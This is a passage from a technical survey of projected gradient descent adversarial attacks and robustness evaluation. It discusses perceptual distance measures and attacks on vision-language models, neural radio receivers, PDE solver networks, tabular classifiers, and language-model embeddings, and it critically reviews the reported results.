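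They also prove that no simple distance can remove the problem entirely. If a distance always places two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, then one labelled example per class is enough to classify every image, because the closest example always has the right label. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. This definition is demanding, though, because it requires all cats to be closer to each other than to any dog. An attack only needs a distance that works near one picture, and the proof doesn't rule out a distance that works better than L-infinity in that small region.

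### Perceptual distances and the reply

Structural similarity (SSIM), an obvious alternative, has similar faults. It equals 1 for identical images, but Sharif and colleagues found a value of only 0.36 between an image and a slightly transformed copy, and 0.89 between photographs of two different animals. A noisy copy of the first animal's photograph scored 0.77, so by SSIM it was less similar to the original than the photograph of the other animal was.

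LPIPS is a learned distance that compares two images by the responses they produce in the layers of a trained network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm ball with the set of images within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, and develops attacks and a training method for that set. It reports that the set closely approximates all the changes that fool a model but that people can't see. The aim is a defence that also works against kinds of change not used in training.

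*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives a sense of scale:

| L-infinity ε | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, nearly as large as the mean, so the same ε distorted some images far more than others. The paper avoids calling even these changes imperceptible, because a low score on either measure does not replace a test with people.

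A perceptual distance such as LPIPS makes PGD harder to run. L-infinity projection clips each pixel value to fixed limits, but there is no simple formula for the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance. The attack has to search for that image by running another network. That network may have adversarial examples of its own, which could make two similar pictures seem far apart or two different ones seem close. Results would also depend on the choice of network, so researchers would have to agree on one before comparing defences.

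The main defence of norm balls is practical. Anyone can check whether an image lies within 8/255 of another, projection takes almost no time, and RobustBench has results for 186 models under a few shared limits. Exact limits also make proofs of robustness possible. A ball can be useful without containing every harmless change, because if a model fails on a change of 4/255 that people can barely see, it has a real weakness. This argument gets weaker as ε grows, since more of the failures may come from changes that alter the image's correct label.

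A compromise is to give each pixel its own limit, smaller in the sky and larger in the fur. The attack could still project by clipping. Redgrave and Czajka use a crude version in training, with a limit of zero for the pixels that matter most to the classification and 8/255 for the rest. Sharif and colleagues note that choosing the limits would take either a reliable automatic method or human judgement for every image.

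## The same attack on inputs other than single-label images

PGD can attack inputs other than images and use losses that don't involve class labels, as long as the input is numeric, the loss has a usable gradient, and there is a practical way to project the changed input back within the allowed limit.

### Questions about pictures

A vision-language model receives a picture $x$ and a written question $q$, and produces its answer one word or word piece at a time. The natural loss is the cross-entropy summed over the pieces $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of the correct answer:

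$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Only the picture changes, so the ball and the projection are the same as for an image classifier.

In December 2025, Fox and colleagues ran an untargeted L-infinity attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about everyday photographs. They counted an answer as correct if it matched, contained, or was contained in any of several human answers.

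| ε | LLaVA accuracy | Fall in points | Llama accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

Llama's largest fall was 10.4 points, at 4/255. Its clean accuracy in the 255/255 run was 41.6%, so the last fall starts from there.

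Fox and colleagues consider Llama the more robust of the two, especially at large radii. However, its clean accuracy in their tests was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how they prepared the prompts or images, so it had fewer right answers to lose. Llama lost a larger share of its initially correct answers than LLaVA did at the smaller radii in the table: 15% against 8% at 2/255, 23% against 10% at 8/255, and 15% against 12% at 16/255.

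The attack was probably weak. At an epsilon of 128/255, which is enough to turn any picture grey, LLaVA still answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, and running both models on grey pictures would show how many. Llama's accuracy also rose between 8/255 and 128/255, although worst-case accuracy cannot rise as epsilon grows. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain part of the rise.

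There are several possible causes. The attack took only 5 steps at the smallest radius and 30 at the largest. The models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds gradient entries below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero. The published update formula includes the picture and the question but no correct answer, so it is unclear which words the loss was computed on. For comparison, Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions written by another open model, OpenFlamingo.

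### Pushing the picture's representation away

An attacker can also leave the answer out of the loss on purpose. The first part of a vision-language model, the image encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers $h(x)$ called an embedding, which the language part then reads. In September 2025, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, attacked this encoder by maximising the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the changed and original pictures:

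$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2^2$$

where $k$ is the length of the embedding. The attack never runs the language part, which saves computation, and the same changed picture serves for every question. The drawback is that a large change in the embedding doesn't have to change the answer.

With this loss, the attack needs a random start, because at δ = 0 the two embeddings are equal, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Near the original, the gradient is approximately $\tfrac{2}{k}J^\top J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025, revised 2026) describes the same problem for any loss that compares a model's new output with its old one. The versions of FGSM and the basic iterative method that Xu and colleagues print start from zero and, in exact arithmetic,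 would return the original picture. The accuracies they measured did change, so their code probably differs from the printed steps.

Xu and colleagues tested visual chain-of-thought, in which the model picks the most relevant region of an image, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the whole image. They ran PGD at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, with 100 steps at the smallest radius and 500 at the largest. The steps add up to between 20ε and 75ε, enough to reach any point in the ball. They plot accuracy at each strength for one model on one set of bird photographs. In these plots, across the different kinds of perturbation, accuracy fell faster with the crop than without it but usually stayed higher.

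For the other datasets, they give one accuracy under PGD per model:

| Dataset | Model | Direct answer, clean and attacked | With crop, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | LLaVA-1.5-7b | 58% → 54% | 76% → 74% |
| CUB (birds) | VisCoT-7b | 58% → 54% | 76% → 74% |
| SROIE (receipts) | LLaVA-1.5-7b | 9% → 3% | 33% → 9% |
| SROIE (receipts) | VisCoT-7b | 10% → 7% | 34.8% → 24% |
| DocVQA (documents) | LLaVA-1.5-7b | 17% → 9% | 21% → 14% |
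| DocVQA (documents) | VisCoT-7b | 11.5% → 5% | 26.5% → 14% |
| TextCaps (photographs with text) | LLaVA-1.5-7b | 52% → 19% | 61.6% → 19% |
| TextCaps (photographs with text) | VisCoT-7b | 56% → 17% | 68% → 20% |

These results are probably all at 8/255, because seven of the eight attacked figures in the last column also appear in a separate test at that setting. The exception is VisCoT on CUB, which has 74% in one place and 46% in the other.

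Xu and colleagues conclude that cropping makes models more fragile, because accuracy fell by an average of 26.3% of its clean value with the crop and 18.6% without it. Those averages cover 12 kinds of perturbation, eight of them ordinary noise, blur or distortion. Under PGD alone, the average relative fall was about the same with the crop (41%) as without it (43%), and the crop made the fall larger in only four of the eight comparisons.

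### Radio signals

A 5G receiver has to recover a block of bits from a noisy radio signal. In some recent designs, a neural network estimates each transmitted bit as a log-likelihood ratio, a number whose sign gives the bit and whose size gives the confidence. A conventional decoder then corrects errors over several rounds, using redundant bits that the transmitter added.

In October 2026, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two such receivers. The input was a grid of 3,584 complex numbers, and the perturbation had to stay within an L2 ball of radius

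$$\epsilon = \sqrt{3584 \times 10^{\text{PSR}/10}}$$

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the perturbation's power with the signal's, in decibels. At −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power and ε is about 18.9. The squared L2 norm is the perturbation's energy, so this L2 ball has a physical meaning, unlike one around a photograph. Projection rescales the whole perturbation, and there is no equivalent of the pixel range. The attack took 100 normalised gradient steps of length ε/10 from a random point on the surface of the ball.

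PGD on the obvious loss, the cross-entropy of the final bits, did little better than one gradient step or random noise of the same power. The decoder uses a function to combine its estimates, and this function flattens when their confidence is high, so each of the first few rounds shrinks the gradient by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The gradient's length at the original signal was about $10^{-7}$ for one receiver and $10^{-9}$ for the other. Normalising the gradient restores its length, but its direction is of little use if the gradient is mostly rounding error.

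Saini and colleagues tried two replacements. One adds up the cross-entropy after each of the ten decoding rounds, so the early rounds supply a usable gradient. The other looks only at the network's estimates before decoding:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0,\; 2 - s_j \ell_j)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the estimate for bit $j$, and $s_j$ is +1 or −1 according to the bit's true value. The loss excludes bits that the network gets right with a confidence of at least 2, and pushes the others further towards the wrong sign. Its gradient had a norm of about $10^{-3}$ for both receivers.

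With this second loss, a perturbation with 10% of the signal's power left errors in about half of one receiver's blocks after decoding. The round-by-round loss needed 32% for the same effect, and random noise needed 71%. These tests applied perturbations computed for one set of radio conditions to another. Under the conditions they were computed for, perturbations from both new losses made nearly every block fail at every power tested, down to 6% of the signal's power.

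The comparison with noise also uses new radio conditions, so the attack with the first loss could have failed partly because it didn't transfer to them. The gradient measurements are more direct evidence of masking. Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly to the signal at the antennas, and they note that a real jammer's signal would first have to travel through the air. Their attack therefore shows a weakness in the receiver model but doesn't demonstrate a practical way to jam it.

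### Predicted solutions of physical equations

Image attacks rely on the correct answer staying the same within the ball. This doesn't hold for a network that predicts how a fluid will flow, because changing the starting state changes the correct solution.

Let $F$ be the network and $G$ a numerical solver, which is slower but trusted. Sun compares three losses:

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|, \qquad \|F(x+\delta) - G(x)\|, \qquad \|F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)\|$$

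The first loss measures how much the prediction changes, the second compares the new prediction with the correct answer for the original input, and the third compares it with the correct answer for the perturbed input. Suppose the true rule is $G(x) = 2x$ and the network has learned $F(x) = 2.1x$. At $x = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the losses are 0.21, 0.31 and 0.11. The network was already wrong by 0.10 at $x = 1$, so the attack added only 0.01 to its error. For a perfect network, the third loss would be zero throughout the ball, while the other two could be large.

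To follow the third loss uphill, the attacker needs derivatives of the solver as well as the network. With $D$ for the derivative at the changed input and $^*$ for its transpose, the gradient of half the squared loss is

$$(DF - DG)^{*}\,(F - G)$$

Sun tested networks for three standard problems. For the Burgers equation, a simple one-dimensional flow, and the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, ε limits the L2 norm of the change to the starting state, and projection rescales that change. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid moving through a porous material, the input is a map of two kinds of material, so a cell can't change by a small amount. The limit is instead on how many cells the attacker may switch to the other material, and each step switches five.

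The table gives the average distance between network and solver at the final changed input, whichever loss the attack maximised.

| Problem and limit | Prediction's movement | Old correct answer | New correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, ε = 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, ε = 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy flow, 100 flips | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy flow, 875 flips | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
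| Navier–Stokes, ε = 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

On Burgers, increasing ε eightfold did not make the first two attacks more effective. Someone who used them would conclude that larger changes to the input barely affect the network, although its error can grow more than fivefold over the same range.

The best update rule also depended on the problem. Sun tried replacing the old perturbation at each step with one on the surface of the ball, in the direction of the current gradient. This worked quickly on Burgers, and a similar rule did well on Darcy flow, but ordinary accumulated steps were much stronger on Navier–Stokes. Sun suggests that the region of high error is broad in the first two problems and narrow in the third.

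Training on attacked inputs with recomputed solutions also helped. On Burgers, an attack raised the original network's loss by 0.0092 on average, but by only 0.0031 after training with the third loss. Training on randomly changed inputs with the old solutions increased the average rise to 0.0428. Keeping the old solutions, as image classification keeps the original labels, can therefore make a network much more vulnerable to attack, though it did not on Darcy flow.

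The Darcy network trained with the third loss was more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input but less accurate than some alternatives on the original kind. Differentiating through a solver requires storing its intermediate states over many time steps, which limited the Navier–Stokes training to six rounds. Even so, average error fell on 1,015 of 1,442 test sets.

### Tables of features

For tabular data, a single ε usually applies to features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The largest radius in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on security data was 0.30, which allows feature $i$ to move by up to $0.30\,\sigma_i$ in its original units, where $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation before scaling.

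Many points in that ball are impossible as real inputs. If connection times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the attack can change a one-second connection to minus two seconds. A yes/no feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 can move from 0 to 0.15. One of the datasets stores protocol, service and connection state as code numbers, and a value between two codes has no meaning. Some features also depend on others, as when the number of packets limits the number of bytes, but an L-infinity ball lets the attack change each one independently.

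The ball can also be too small. Someone building a phishing page can make its address as long as they like and isn't limited to a change of 0.30 standard deviations. Robust accuracy measured this way may therefore be too low for some features and too high for others.

An evaluator can restrict the allowed set in several ways:

- Give each feature its own interval, with no room for features outside the attacker's control and room in one direction for quantities that can only grow. Projection is still clipping.
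- Restrict counts and flags to valid values, and check the prediction again after rounding.
- Search over categories by trying substitutions, because neighbouring code numbers need not mean similar things.
- Let the attack change only the independent features $u$, and compute the full record $r(u)$ from them. If $r$ is differentiable, backpropagation through it gives the gradient for $u$, so the dependent features always agree with the rest.

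Rajhans and Khawarev leave projection onto valid records to future work, so their results are for unrestricted changes. They note that assuming an attacker can make such changes is more reasonable for phishing pages, where the attacker controls most features, than for network traffic.

Tabular data is also difficult to attack with PGD because many systems that use it rely on decision trees, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to step in. Estimating the gradient from small changes to the input didn't help much. On phishing data, boosted trees had an average accuracy of 0.980 across the radii under such an attack, compared with 0.981 on clean data. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradient, the average was 0.362.

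### Words, embeddings and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest possible edit inserts, deletes or replaces a whole token, so text has no equivalent of raising a pixel by one brightness step.

The model does turn every token into a vector of numbers before processing it, and PGD can work on those vectors. For a text with token embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the attacker's problem becomes

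$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L(f(e_1+\delta_1, \dots, e_n+\delta_n),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

For a text classifier, $L$ is the usual cross-entropy. For a model that generates text, it is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the desired response. Each step follows the normalised gradient, and projection rescales any $\delta_i$ longer than ε to length ε. No clipping is needed because there is no valid range to enforce.

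Running PGD on text embeddings almost never produces the embedding of real text, so nobody could type in the result. The attack is useful in training, where the defender runs a few PGD steps on the embeddings and then updates the weights so that the model still gives the right output, as in adversarial training of image classifiers. This avoids a slow search over word substitutions, but it directly covers only substitutions whose vectors lie inside the epsilon ball, so the defender still has to test the finished model on edited text.

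Whether ε is large or small depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose they have length 1 and the nearest other token is 0.6 away. With ε = 0.1, every point in the ball is much closer to the original token than to any other. Above 0.3, the balls around those two tokens overlap, and at 0.6 each ball contains the other token. Training at that size pushes the model to give the same output for both tokens, which is harmful if the difference between them matters to the task.

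A limit on the whole text can let an attack move a single token much further than a per-token limit would. If 100 tokens each move by 0.1, the combined L2 length is 1.0. Under a single limit of 1.0 for the whole text, the attack could instead move one token by 1.0, far past its nearest neighbour.

The embeddings can also change during training. If training doubles them and halves the weights applied to them, the model's outputs stay the same, but a fixed ε is now half as large relative to the embeddings. The model can then appear more robust without learning anything. Freezing the embeddings, normalising them, or setting ε as a fraction of their current length prevents this.

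Latent adversarial training applies the same attack to a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It adds δ to the activations and runs only the remaining layers. Activations can differ greatly in size between layers, so each layer needs its own ε. It is also harder to tell whether a perturbation is realistic, because there may be no text that produces the changed activations.

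To protect ordinary performance, the defender can train on clean and perturbed versions together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[ L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda \max_{\delta} L_{\text{perturbed}} \right]$$

A larger λ or ε trains the model more strongly to ignore small differences between vectors, including some that carry meaning. The defender therefore has to measure accuracy on ordinary tasks at several values of both.

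The extra computation is easier to predict. Seven PGD steps on the embeddings add seven full passes to every update, as they do for images. If the attack starts halfway through a network whose layers all need equal computation, seven steps add only about three and a half full passes, because the first half runs once and every step reuses its output.
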